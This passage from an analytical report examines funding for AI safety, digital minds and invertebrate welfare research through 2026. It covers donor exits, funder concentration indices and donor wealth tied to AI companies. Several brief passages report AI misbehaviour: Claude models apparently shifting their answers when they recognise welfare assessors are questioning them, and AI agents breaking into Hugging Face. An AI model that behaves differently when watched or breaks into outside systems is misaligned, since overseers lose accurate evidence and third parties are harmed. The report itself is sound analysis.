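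The fees could still change Lightcone's finances. A 3% fee on $45 million would be $1.35 million, equal to most of the $1.7 million that donors gave to LessWrong and Lightcone's other non-venue projects in 2025. The real amount will be lower because large donors pay reduced rates and Lightcone waived its fee for the Long-Term Future Fund. Lightcone is also looking for business elsewhere. With Manifund, it started Surplus, a twelve-week programme for founders of for-profit companies. The two organisations expect charities with money from Anthropic's employees and the OpenAI Foundation to buy those companies' services (Manifund and Lightcone Infrastructure, 2026).

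## Digital minds and animal welfare research after the exits

Rethink Priorities studied both invertebrates and digital minds, so Good Ventures' decisions in June 2024 cost it funding for both. Unlike Lightcone, it kept Open Philanthropy's support for its other work. *Rethink Priorities: 2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (Davis, Greig and colleagues, 2025) lists surveys about AI and research on farmed salmon among the year's projects for Open Philanthropy, which was also matching up to $400,000 of donations to the group's global health research. In this case Good Ventures did roughly what it had announced by stopping its funding for particular subjects without cutting off the organisation.

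### What Rethink Priorities lost

In January 2024, five months before the announcement, Open Philanthropy recommended $2.1 million for Rethink Priorities. According to Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities General Support 2024* (2024), the money was for several programmes, including animal welfare and Worldview Investigations, the team that studies digital minds. The record doesn't break down the sum by programme, so it is unclear how much went to subjects that Good Ventures then stopped funding.

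Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Animal Welfare Research* lists an older, more specific grant of $468,004 over two years, from September 2022, for research on the welfare and sentience of poorly understood species. That grant would have ended around September 2024 anyway, so the exit mainly removed the chance to renew it.

In his reply to Tremlett in November 2024, Greig wrote that the Navigation Fund had agreed to support Rethink Priorities' insect work through 2026. The group's projects on wild animals and on other invertebrates, such as shrimp, still had no secure funding. It had raised some money to replace what he thought it had lost for digital sentience, but nobody had made a long-term commitment. He gave no sums.

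Greig named both invertebrates and wild animals as areas where the exit hurt, but his two examples of affected research were about shrimp and farmed insects. *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, by a staff member at the charity Wild Animal Initiative, says that Rethink Priorities' wild-animal programme had not been receiving Open Philanthropy money for wild-animal welfare. Most of the lost money had probably paid for invertebrate work, and the wild-animal programme probably lost a potential donor more than an existing one.

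Hannah Tookey, a development officer at Rethink Priorities, said the group was unable to fill the gap by giving unrestricted funds to invertebrate and wild-animal work. In stronger years it had put close to $500,000 of such funds into animal welfare, and its best-known project on comparing the welfare of different species had depended on them.

The group's total spending is a poor measure of the damage. It spent $11.4 million in 2023 and produced about 160 pieces of research, according to Longterm Wiki. For 2025, Davis and colleagues estimate expenses of $5.75 million and count 180 outputs. But their 2025 figures have no line for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a large project that was about to become independent, so the two spending totals probably cover different sets of projects.

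### How researchers study digital minds

Digital minds researchers study whether AI systems could be conscious or have interests that matter morally, and what people should do while they don't know. Companies may create suffering on a very large scale if AI systems can suffer and everyone assumes they can't. But if people are wrongly convinced that AI systems suffer, sympathy could get in the way of controlling dangerous ones.

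One method is to work out which features each scientific theory of consciousness requires and then check whether an AI system has them. Patrick Butlin and collaborators published a report using this method in 2023 and updated it in 2025. Rethink Priorities' Digital Consciousness Model combines many theories, which requires deciding how much to trust each one. Suppose a system has a 20 percent chance of being conscious if one theory is right and a 2 percent chance if another is. Someone who finds the theories equally plausible would estimate an 11 percent chance overall, while someone who is 90 percent confident in the second would estimate 3.8 percent, even if they agreed on every fact about the system.

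Another method is to ask models about their feelings and preferences. Robert Long, who founded the nonprofit Eleos AI, described doing this with Claude in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours. Before Anthropic released the model, Long's team asked it how it felt about being deployed and what it preferred. Claude tended to describe loneliness between conversations. Long found this hard to take at face value because a model has no evident way of noticing the time between conversations. Claude could have learned from its training data what an AI system would be expected to feel.

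The philosopher David Chalmers argues that no available test can settle whether an AI system is conscious, and that the evidence on both sides is weak, according to *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI* (Digital Minds Newsletter, June 2026).

Open Philanthropy had funded research on digital minds before Good Ventures declined in 2024 to make the subject a focus area. Longterm Wiki's *Université de Montréal — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* lists a grant of $210,552 for a project on AI consciousness and moral patienthood, meaning whether a system's interests count morally. A companion entry, *Mila — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, lists another $237,931 for the project's partner, an AI institute in Montreal.

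### The groups and their work

In May 2025, Longview Philanthropy's *Digital sentience funding opportunities* estimated that only a few dozen people worked in the field full time. The table, drawn largely from the Digital Minds Newsletter, lists the main output of four groups.

| Group | 2024 and 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | An estimate of how many digital minds could exist by 2050, and an early version of its Digital Consciousness Model | A paper with the model's initial results, and a report on whether consciousness requires biology |
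| Eleos AI | *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (with New York University's centre), an outside assessment of Claude Opus 4, and a conference in November 2025 | An outside review of Claude Mythos, and plans for a second conference in September |
| Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy, New York University | *The Moral Circle*, a book by its director, Jeff Sebo, and a summit in March 2025 | A summit in April with about 80 participants |
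| Sentience Institute | Articles on public opinion about digital minds | Two papers on how people perceive and use AI systems |

Money and staff are easiest to trace at Rethink Priorities and Eleos. Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigations team expected to spend $825,000 in 2025, but only part of that was for digital minds because the team also compares charitable causes and studies animal sentience. Impala's *Eleos AI Research Inc*, a profile with an AI-generated summary, reports that Eleos had revenue of $762,200 in 2024 and a budget of about $300,000, and that no funder provided half or more of the revenue. If those figures are right, Eleos raised about two and a half times its annual budget in the same year that Good Ventures declined to fund work on digital minds.

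Eleos still had only three people in November 2025. By June 2026 it had four senior staff, including Butlin, and was hiring research scientists and a head of operations.

The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, which had published work on digital minds, closed in 2025, according to Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025*. Two nonprofits, PRISM and the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, opened the same year. By May 2026 a group at Cambridge was teaching an online introductory course.

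### Who paid for digital minds research

In June 2024 Berger asked donors who were interested in digital minds to contact Open Philanthropy. The first large public call for proposals came in May 2025, when Longview, the Navigation Fund and the Swiss foundation Macroscopic announced the Digital Sentience Consortium. It offered fellowships for researchers, fellowships for people changing careers, and grants for applied projects, with a deadline of 9 July. A researcher who had counted on Open Philanthropy's interest in mid-2024 would therefore have waited more than a year to have an application under review.

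Longview's grantmaker planned to try many approaches and see which ones worked, because there was no established route into the field. The grantmaker, an economist by training, wrote that there was "no particular reason" to be one of the few people making grants on digital sentience, except that the subject was important and neglected. With so few grantmakers, an applicant rejected by one had few others to apply to.

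Longview Philanthropy ran a second call in 2026, without naming the Navigation Fund or Macroscopic as partners. Its *Request for Proposals* offered grants of $50,000 to $2 million for organisations and projects, and research fellowships of $55,000 to $150,000 a year for one or two years. The deadline was 24 July. Applicants had to say what they would do without the money, which gives Longview unusually direct evidence of the difference its grants make, though applicants have an obvious reason to exaggerate that difference.

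Longview Philanthropy's priorities for digital minds had shifted since 2025. *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* asks for more work on what would make an experience good or bad for an AI system, a question that had received much less attention than whether AI systems are conscious. Longview had also become more interested in how society should respond if people come to believe that AI systems matter morally, whether or not that belief is correct.

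How much these funders have spent is harder to establish. Longview has a private digital minds fund for donors giving more than $100,000, but it reports on its private funds directly to donors. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* found a published figure only for Longview's Frontier AI Fund, which covers other work. Macroscopic planned to give up to $100 million in 2026 across AI welfare, animal welfare, AI misuse, cooperation between AI systems and several other causes. Its only named AI programme is in governance.

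The Navigation Fund has since passed its digital sentience work to the Astera Institute, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*. Jed McCaleb founded both the fund and the institute, so the transfer did not bring in a new donor. Astera also plans to spend more than $600 million over a decade on neuroscience, including how brains produce conscious experience. That is far more than anyone has offered for digital minds, but a philosopher working on AI welfare could not expect much of it because it is for studying brains.

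It is unclear what Coefficient Giving has funded in this area since Good Ventures reopened it to recommendations in October 2025. Two months later, the Digital Minds Newsletter said only that Good Ventures "appears now open" to such work. Coefficient Giving's public grants database cannot fully show what it has funded because it omits some grants, including a $160 million AI safety grant that Coefficient Giving announced in July 2026. Digital minds research had already attracted other funders before Good Ventures returned, so that return cannot explain the growth in 2025.

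### Money and access from AI companies

In 2024, Anthropic supported *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, the report by Eleos and New York University's centre. It then hired Kyle Fish to work on AI welfare, opened a fellowship programme that includes the subject, and let Claude end distressing conversations. It also hired Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher formerly at Open Philanthropy. In May 2025, Anthropic published 123 pages about Claude 4's testing and behaviour, including 22 on whether the model might matter morally. Google DeepMind has also hired people to work on these questions, and the company Conscium provided PRISM's seed money.

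A grant from an AI company frees a research group from Good Ventures' preferences, but it creates a conflict of interest because the company sells the system under study, and a finding that the system suffers could cost it money. Long made a related point about factory farming, where people were bad at caring about unfamiliar minds partly because not caring was profitable. The conflict could also bias research toward finding an inner life, since some customers may like a product that seems to have one. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has warned developers against creating that impression.

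Access may matter more than money. An outside group can assess an unreleased model only if the company lets it, and the company also controls the training that shapes the model's answers. If a company trains a model to sound calm when asked about its circumstances, an assessor who interviews the model will hear calm answers and learn little about whether anything is wrong.

Zvi Mowshowitz raised this objection to Anthropic's assessments in 2026. He thought Claude Opus 4.8 had learned how to respond to welfare questions instead of reflecting on its own states. For the later Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, he cited measurements from Anthropic's own report of internal activity associated with emotions. This activity appeared to shift markedly towards happier emotions once the model recognised that the welfare team was asking. He also credited Anthropic with leading the industry in doing such assessments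 at all.

A company's attitude can also change quickly. Google fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had said publicly that one of its chatbots was sentient, but three years later Google researchers organised a conference on AI consciousness. A group that relied on one company's goodwill would have been unwise to expect either attitude to last.

Eleos seems fairly well protected financially, since no funder supplied half of its 2024 revenue. It depends more on Anthropic for access than on any one funder for money, because its best-known assessments are of Anthropic's models. It is unclear how much Anthropic gave for the 2024 report. Longview's 2026 call could reduce the problem a little, because it invites research on whether companies' welfare measures work and on the use of outside auditors. But Longview would also pay for people to take positions at existing AI organisations. The field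 has a few dozen full-time researchers, so even a handful of moves into companies would noticeably reduce the number who can criticise those companies freely.

### Wild animals and invertebrates

Wild-animal welfare researchers study what life is like for animals outside human care and whether people can improve it, for example by controlling disease or fitting windows that birds don't fly into. Research on invertebrate welfare is mostly about farmed insects and shrimp. Neither subject has much to do with AI, but they make a useful comparison because Good Ventures announced that it was withdrawing from both at the same time as it declined to fund work on digital minds.

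Open Philanthropy had been Wild Animal Initiative's largest funder, providing about half of its budget. In the summer of 2024 the charity learned that this funding would end. Some months later the Navigation Fund said it would sustain funding through 2026 for all the recurring grantees that Open Philanthropy's farm animal team could no longer support. These grantees included Wild Animal Initiative and New York University's wild-animal welfare programme. The commitment was not binding, and its total value is unclear.

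According to a reply under Open Philanthropy's announcement, the farm animal welfare budget would stay the same, and money from the abandoned subjects would go to other work on farmed animals. In February 2026 Coefficient Giving invited proposals worth about $7 million for reducing the suffering of fish during capture and slaughter. The decision may therefore have helped fish researchers, even though insect researchers lost a funder.

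Work on the abandoned subjects continued through 2025. Rethink Priorities coordinated the main insect welfare organisations and wrote a research agenda with Wild Animal Initiative on how insecticides affect insect welfare. It also began a database of practical ways to help wild animals. Shortages of staff and suitable contractors slowed some of its animal projects. It had recently raised money for someone to lead its work on insects, shrimp and wild animals, and wanted another $100,000 to train about five researchers.

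Rethink Priorities has also looked for people to start new organisations in these areas, offering three to six months of pay while they try out an idea. It wrote in *RP is looking for project founders in neglected animal areas* that the aim was to help the movement absorb more money in the near future, which suggests it did not think its field was running out of donors.

Other funders were small compared with the AI donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $2 million to $4 million in a 2026 animal welfare round. Applications closed on 24 June, and by 1 November the fund had not published the results. The round covers animal welfare in general, so work on insects and wild animals may receive only part of the money.

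The Navigation Fund's commitment ends at the end of 2026, and it is unclear whether the fund will renew it. If the fund has been paying the half of Wild Animal Initiative's budget that used to come from Open Philanthropy, and does not renew, the charity will lose that funding again, two and a half years after the first loss.

### Which research recovered faster

Animal groups replaced their lost money sooner, but digital minds research has since gained more new funders and organisations.

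| | Digital minds | Wild animals and invertebrates |
|---|---|---|
| Clearest known loss | Rethink Priorities' funding, of unknown size | About half of Wild Animal Initiative's budget |
| First large replacement | Call for proposals in May 2025 | The Navigation Fund's commitment, by November 2024 |
| Later support | Second Longview call in 2026, and AI companies' own programmes | Survival and Flourishing Fund round of $2 million to $4 million for all animal welfare |

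Rethink Priorities' accounts support the first half of this. On 30 September 2025 its animal welfare team had $1,405,000 in hand and expected to spend $1,595,000 that year, enough for about ten and a half months at that rate. The Worldview Investigations team had $445,000 against expected spending of $825,000, enough for about six and a half months. The comparison is imperfect because the animal team also worked on fish and other subjects that Good Ventures still supported. But the figures suggest that enthusiasm for digital minds had not yet made the team studying them more financially secure.

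The size of the funding gap does little to explain why digital minds research was slow to recover. A smaller gap should be easier to fill, so the field should have recovered first. If the "few dozen" full-time researchers of May 2025 were 36 people, paying all of them at the rates in Longview's 2026 call would cost between $2 million and $5.4 million a year. Macroscopic alone could have afforded that out of its 2026 budget.

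The type of funding gap better explains why animal welfare groups found new money faster than digital minds researchers. Wild Animal Initiative and the other recurring grantees already had staff, budgets and a record of past grants, so a new donor could take over the payments. Digital minds researchers mostly lost potential grants that Open Philanthropy had considered but not made. To replace those, someone had to decide what the field needed, write a call for applications, find applicants and judge them. The Navigation Fund took part in both efforts, so the difference in speed was probably not due only to one donor caring more about animals.

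Having more donors did not get digital minds research funded faster either. The Navigation Fund alone rescued much of the animal work within five months, while three digital minds funders took almost a year to open their first joint call. Having more donors may better explain the later growth of digital minds research. Groups in that field could apply to Longview or seek support from Macroscopic, individuals and AI companies, while the animal groups that the Navigation Fund rescued came to depend on it much as they had depended on Good Ventures.

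Public interest in AI consciousness rose, but much of it came too late to have caused the first funding. Anthropic had supported the first report in 2024, and Longview issued its call in May 2025. The BBC, *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* all covered the subject in 2025. In 2026 the biologist Richard Dawkins declared that Claude was conscious, and Pope Leo XIV wrote in an encyclical that AI systems feel neither joy nor pain. When Longview's grantmaker explained why the subject was attracting interest, he or she cited Anthropic's 22 pages and the views of scientists, not press coverage.

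The early growth therefore more likely came from interest among AI companies and researchers than from public interest. By 2026, however, public opinion was affecting what funders wanted. Longview noted that the idea of conscious AI had already reached the news, and offered to pay for opinion tracking and for work to establish experts the public could trust. Insects and shrimp had no comparable source of attention, and no industry was hiring people to find out whether these animals suffer.

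## How concentrated AI safety funding is in 2026

By late 2026, AI safety had much more money and more large funders than before either shock. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists 13 funders as of 1 November. Those with 2025 figures gave about $566 million that year, and the projections for 2026 total about $1.85 billion.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, projected | Share of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
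| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | 2% |
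| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 1% |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million | 2% |

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Astralis pools donations for AI safety work, mainly in Europe and Asia. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also has several donors and tries to fill urgent gaps quickly.

### The concentration index

Economists use the Herfindahl index to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, and it works for funders too. The index is the sum of the squares of each funder's share of the total. A field with one funder scores 1, and a field with ten equal funders scores 0.10. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same score.

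In 2025 Coefficient Giving supplied 72 percent of the listed money. The square of that share is 0.52, and all the other funders add only 0.02, for an index of 0.54. On the 2026 projections the index is

0.54² + 0.135² + 0.108² + … = 0.33.

The table below also applies the formula to the 2022 grants of Open Philanthropy, the Future Fund, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund.

| Year | Largest funder's share | Index | Equivalent number of equal funders |
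|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 62% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 2022, without the Future Fund | 86% | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| 2025 | 72% | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 2026, projected | 54% | 0.33 | 3.0 |

On these figures, the field depends less on its largest funder than it did in 2025, and much less than it did just after FTX failed. But the index measures only how the giving is divided among donors and doesn't account for how long any donor will keep giving. In the 2022 rows, the Future Fund made the field look less concentrated than it was in 2025, and then the fund closed within days.

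A simpler test is to exclude the largest funder, Coefficient Giving. Without it, the total is $157 million for 2025 and $852 million for 2026. The 2026 figure is about twice what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025.

### How far to trust the projections

Coefficient Giving's $1 billion allocation covers all catastrophic risks, including biosecurity. By 1 November its public database listed about $287 million of 2026 grants from the two funds that the bulletin counts as AI safety. It had also announced three large awards that are not in the database: $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to the research group Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. The grants and awards together total a little over half of the $1 billion.

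The 2025 figure is uncertain too, because $85 million of the $409 million came from a general fund for catastrophic risks. Using the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reports for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding lowers that year's index to 0.50.

The $250 million figure for the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list of recipients. The programme also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so only part of the money may go to AI safety. The $200 million figure for Longview comes from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. In a later job posting, it said only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger" than 2025.

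The index changes a good deal if these projections are wrong.

| Assumption about 2026 | Coefficient Giving's share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| All projections are right | 54% | 0.33 |
| Only $800 million of Coefficient Giving's money goes to AI | 48% | 0.28 |
| The OpenAI Foundation gives nothing to AI safety | 62% | 0.42 |
| The OpenAI Foundation gives nothing and Longview stays at $60 million | 68% | 0.48 |

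In the last case, most of the improvement since 2025 disappears. That case is pessimistic, but it shows how much the apparent progress depends on two funders that have published few details of their 2026 giving.

The table of funders also counts some money twice. For example, grants that BlueDot makes with money from Coefficient Giving count towards both funders' totals. Astralis and Macroscopic are jointly running a funding call worth about $10 million. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* describes the call as support for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. SFF's row includes causes other than AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) finds that about $29 million of the year's $34.33 million went to AI.

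On the other hand, the bulletin leaves out many funders; Manifund's own database of past grants covers more than 800. The total excludes AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, Nvidia's promise of computing power worth $250 million over five years for safety and security research in Britain, and Humanity AI, a joint programme of several foundations. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists recipients such as the AI Now Institute, which works on AI's effects on labour and the climate, so whether Humanity AI's grants count as AI safety funding depends on the definition. If the missing funders gave $200 million in small amounts, the 2026 index would fall to about 0.27.

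Applicants may face a more concentrated field than any of these figures suggest. Only six of the 13 funders accept general applications, and together they expect to give $142 million, about 8 percent of the total. Coefficient Giving invites proposals on some subjects but finds most of its grants through its own research. The OpenAI Foundation offers no way to apply for AI safety money.

Small donors have also lost options. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, the same year the Long-Term Future Fund closed. Longview's fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025.

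### Counting donors instead of funds

A list of funds can hide a donor who gives through several of them. Tallinn funded the whole 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. In the main round of 2026, SFF recommended $63.13 million, of which Tallinn funded $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. SFF appears to have nearly doubled its giving in a year, but Tallinn's contribution stayed almost the same, and the whole increase came from Moskovitz, the field's largest donor.

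Counting by donor could raise or lower the index. Moskovitz also planned to give about $5 million through the first round of Lightcone Commons. If all of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion comes from him and Tuna, the couple supply 56 percent of the 2026 money and the index rises slightly to 0.35. But other donors provided about 15 percent of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. If other donors still provide that share, and are all fairly small, the couple's share is 48 percent and the index is about 0.27.

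Which count matters depends on what goes wrong. If Moskovitz lost his fortune, as Bankman-Fried did, every grant he pays for would be at risk, whoever chose it. If Coefficient Giving's staff lost interest in a subject, a group working on it could still get Moskovitz's money through SFF, where other people evaluate the applications. It is less clear what would happen if Moskovitz himself lost interest, because donors to an SFF round can adjust the final amounts.

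If many new donors follow Coefficient Giving's advice, AI safety funding will come from more people, but the same staff will choose the grants. Coefficient Giving expects the AI boom to bring "a surge of new philanthropy". It is looking for partners who give more than $250,000 a year, and in October 2026 it appointed Joe Huston to lead its work with them.

A second funder also doesn't always bring extra money. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, an evaluator in SFF's 2026 round complained that colleagues paid too little attention to what other donors would cover anyway. The evaluator wrote that, in many cases, Good Ventures is happy for flexible donors to skip the organisations it fully funds and support projects it won't. If a group needs $1 million and Good Ventures will fill whatever gap remains, a $300,000 grant from SFF leaves the group's budget unchanged and gives Good Ventures $300,000 more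 to spend elsewhere. The group does gain a relationship with another funder, which could help it if Good Ventures left.

### SFF's 2026 round

SFF divides its evaluators into panels called tracks, and its donors decide how much to rely on each evaluator. It also adds a simulated evaluator whose estimates are the average of everyone's.

| Panel | Estimate for 2026 | Recommended, 2025 | Recommended, 2026 |
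|---|---|---|---|
| Main | $10–20 million | $14.97 million | $13.49 million |
| Freedom | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $31.22 million |
| Fairness | $2–4 million | $1.80 million | $8.02 million |
| Simulated average | None | $3.58 million | $10.40 million |
| Total | $14–28 million | $34.33 million | $63.13 million |

The Freedom panel directed $31 million, about eight times the top of its estimate, but SFF did not necessarily spend all of that on freedom. In 2025, when the panel also exceeded its estimate, its evaluators recommended $1.56 million of the $1.61 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risk of extinction from AI. Applications that targeted freedom alone got only $1.11 million from all the panels. The 2026 result more likely reflects the donors' trust in particular evaluators than an interest in freedom.

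The round also caused several disputes. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the process, can refuse to handle a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. In 2026 it asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposals. SFC first told evaluators that this panel could approve or veto grants. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) describes the opinions as non-binding and calls the earlier statement a miscommunication, for which SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, takes responsibility.

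Four of the nine have agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. At least three of them received recommendations in SFF's 2025 round, so SFC was asking some groups for confidential opinions on possible competitors for funding. SFC asked them because organisations in the same field are the most likely to know about a proposal's dangers.

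Ashkie acknowledged in September that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. SFC had also declined to handle some of the grants that evaluators recommended. In October SFF withdrew its recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth, citing public statements it found contrary to its values. He had already received a quick grant.

*SFF is very suboptimal*, written by one of the evaluators, criticizes the five-month wait for decisions and the buggy software the evaluators struggled with. The evaluator still guessed that SFF's choices achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. SFC replied that it had received about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, and that its quick grants in April and May totaled more than $8 million.

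These disputes are relevant to concentration because Tallinn and Moskovitz both rely on SFC as an intermediary. A group that SFC turns away loses its chance at money from either donor in that round.

### Wealth tied to AI companies

Funders' money is increasingly linked because many donors' wealth depends on the same few companies, but the index treats each funder's money as independent.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* puts the company's value at $1.5 trillion. The shares sold at $83 in the offering and closed at $88.91 the next day, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

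Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors. He and Tuna moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit in a *New York Times* article excerpted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. It may be Good Ventures, but the couple have not confirmed this. The transfer doesn't protect grantees from a fall in the share price, because a nonprofit that holds the shares would have less to give away.

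Other funders in the table have had similar interests. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor. Other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt of Schmidt Sciences, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic. It is unclear how much each of them still owns. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its 26 percent stake in OpenAI, which was worth about $130 billion in October 2026, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026).

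The largest expected source of new money is Anthropic. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity. The company offered to match early employees' donated shares three to one, and it says roughly half its staff take part in donation matching. It has also promised 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion if the company were valued at $1.5 trillion. AI safety groups may get little of that fund, because Anthropic says its safety research will continue inside the company and has suggested AI's effects on jobs as one use for the fund.

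Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Most of the projected money would go to other causes, but if one-twentieth of it went to AI safety, funding for the field would more than double from its 2026 total.

The money will not all arrive at once. Shareholders in a newly listed company usually agree not to sell for a fixed period, called a lock-up. In August 2026 Anthropic was considering longer lock-ups than usual, according to Newsquawk's *Anthropic considers letting shareholders sell in IPO, reports The Information*. It had also considered making ordinary employees sell through plans that set the terms of their trades in advance, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*.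 Employees under such rules could not sell quickly if the price began to fall.

Even a successful company's share price can fall a lot. SpaceX listed at $135 a share in June 2026 and closed 12 percent lower, at $118.24, on 23 July, according to a news item alongside The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. When SpaceX's first lock-up ended in August, the number of shares available to trade more than doubled. A charity that budgets on the first day's price assumes that sales after a lock-up ends will not push the price down.

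### From share prices to grants

Suppose a foundation has $1 billion, including $600 million in AI companies. It follows the 20-year rule that Open Philanthropy considered in 2023 and spends 8 percent of its capital a year. It has already promised $48 million of next year's budget to groups with multi-year grants when AI share prices halve.

| | Before the fall | After the fall |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares | $600 million | $300 million |
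| Other assets | $400 million | $400 million |
| Annual budget (8 percent) | $80 million | $56 million |
| Already promised | $48 million | $48 million |
| Left for new grants and renewals | $32 million | $8 million |

The foundation's capital has fallen by 30 percent, but the money for new grants and renewals has fallen by 75 percent. New organisations and those whose grants are about to end bear almost the whole loss.

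A research group that received $1 million a year from each of five such foundations would have a concentration index of 0.20, which looks safe. If one foundation closed for a reason unrelated to share prices, the group would lose a fifth of its income. But when share prices halve, all five foundations cut back together. If two of the group's five grants are then up for renewal, and each has a one-in-four chance of being renewed, the group can expect to lose $1.5 million of its $5 million. If all five are up for renewal, it can expect to lose $3.75 million.

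A foundation could reduce the impact by temporarily spending more than 8 percent. Open Philanthropy had that option when its assets fell in 2022 but raised its funding bar instead, partly because FTX had failed.

One advantage of donors whose wealth is in AI shares is that if AI companies become much more powerful, the shares will probably be worth more, so these donors will have more to give when the danger is greatest. They lose this advantage if share prices fall while the technology keeps improving, perhaps because competition destroys profits or the companies cannot pay for the computing power they have ordered. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and about $800 billion of computing commitments when it filed to go public. Mowshowitz also notes that it was profitable, so these commitments do not mean it is about to fail.

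### Safeguards and their limits

A donor who owns shares in AI companies has a financial interest in the rules its grantees may propose for those companies. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI labs is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Stan's example is Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood relies on a large grant from Coefficient Giving. But Moskovitz made his first fortune at Facebook, so Stan's description probably fits the money donors expect better than the grants they have already made.

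Coefficient Giving has tried to remove part of the conflict. It sometimes invests in for-profit companies working on AI safety or biosecurity. In October 2026 it announced that by default the Against Malaria Foundation would receive its shares in these companies, and that neither it nor Good Ventures would keep them. If a company profits from a policy that Coefficient Giving's grantees support, the gain on those shares would then fund bed nets. The foundation understands that these investments may total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

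The separation may be less complete than it looks, because Good Ventures already supports the same charity with cash. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced $212 million from Good Ventures for the charity's bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If the charity's shares rose by $100 million and Good Ventures then gave it $100 million less in cash, Good Ventures would be as well off as if it had kept the shares. Nothing suggests it plans to do this, but the safeguard would be stronger if the shares went to a charity that Good Ventures would never otherwise fund. The policy also covers only new investments, so it excludes the Anthropic stake that Moskovitz and Tuna gave away in 2025.

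Astralis goes further by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. It has well over a dozen donors, none of whom dominates, and by August it had raised more than $60 million for 2026. This makes it harder for a company to influence its grants. But the rule, as Astralis describes it, doesn't exclude investors who own many AI shares and have never worked at an AI company, so a fall in share prices could still reduce its income. Astralis is also giving up the employees' donations that much of the field hopes to receive, and a smaller group with fewer alternatives might not be able to do without them.

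Grantees can protect themselves by finding several funders. FAR.AI, the research nonprofit that ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five main supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund, which belongs to an industry body founded by AI companies. FAR.AI expects having several funders to help it "weather funding environment changes".

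FAR.AI does not say how much each of the five funders gave, and the amounts probably differ widely. SFF recommended $919,000 for it in 2025, about 3 percent of the $30 million. Schmidt Sciences spent roughly $10 million on 27 AI safety projects that year, and the AI Safety Fund started with little more than $10 million for all its grants. Unless one of these made an unusually large award, most of the money probably came from Coefficient Giving. The AI Safety Fund now appears to be winding down. FAR.AI is still better placed than a group with one funder because it already has other funders to ask if Coefficient Giving leaves, but they could not easily replace the lost money.

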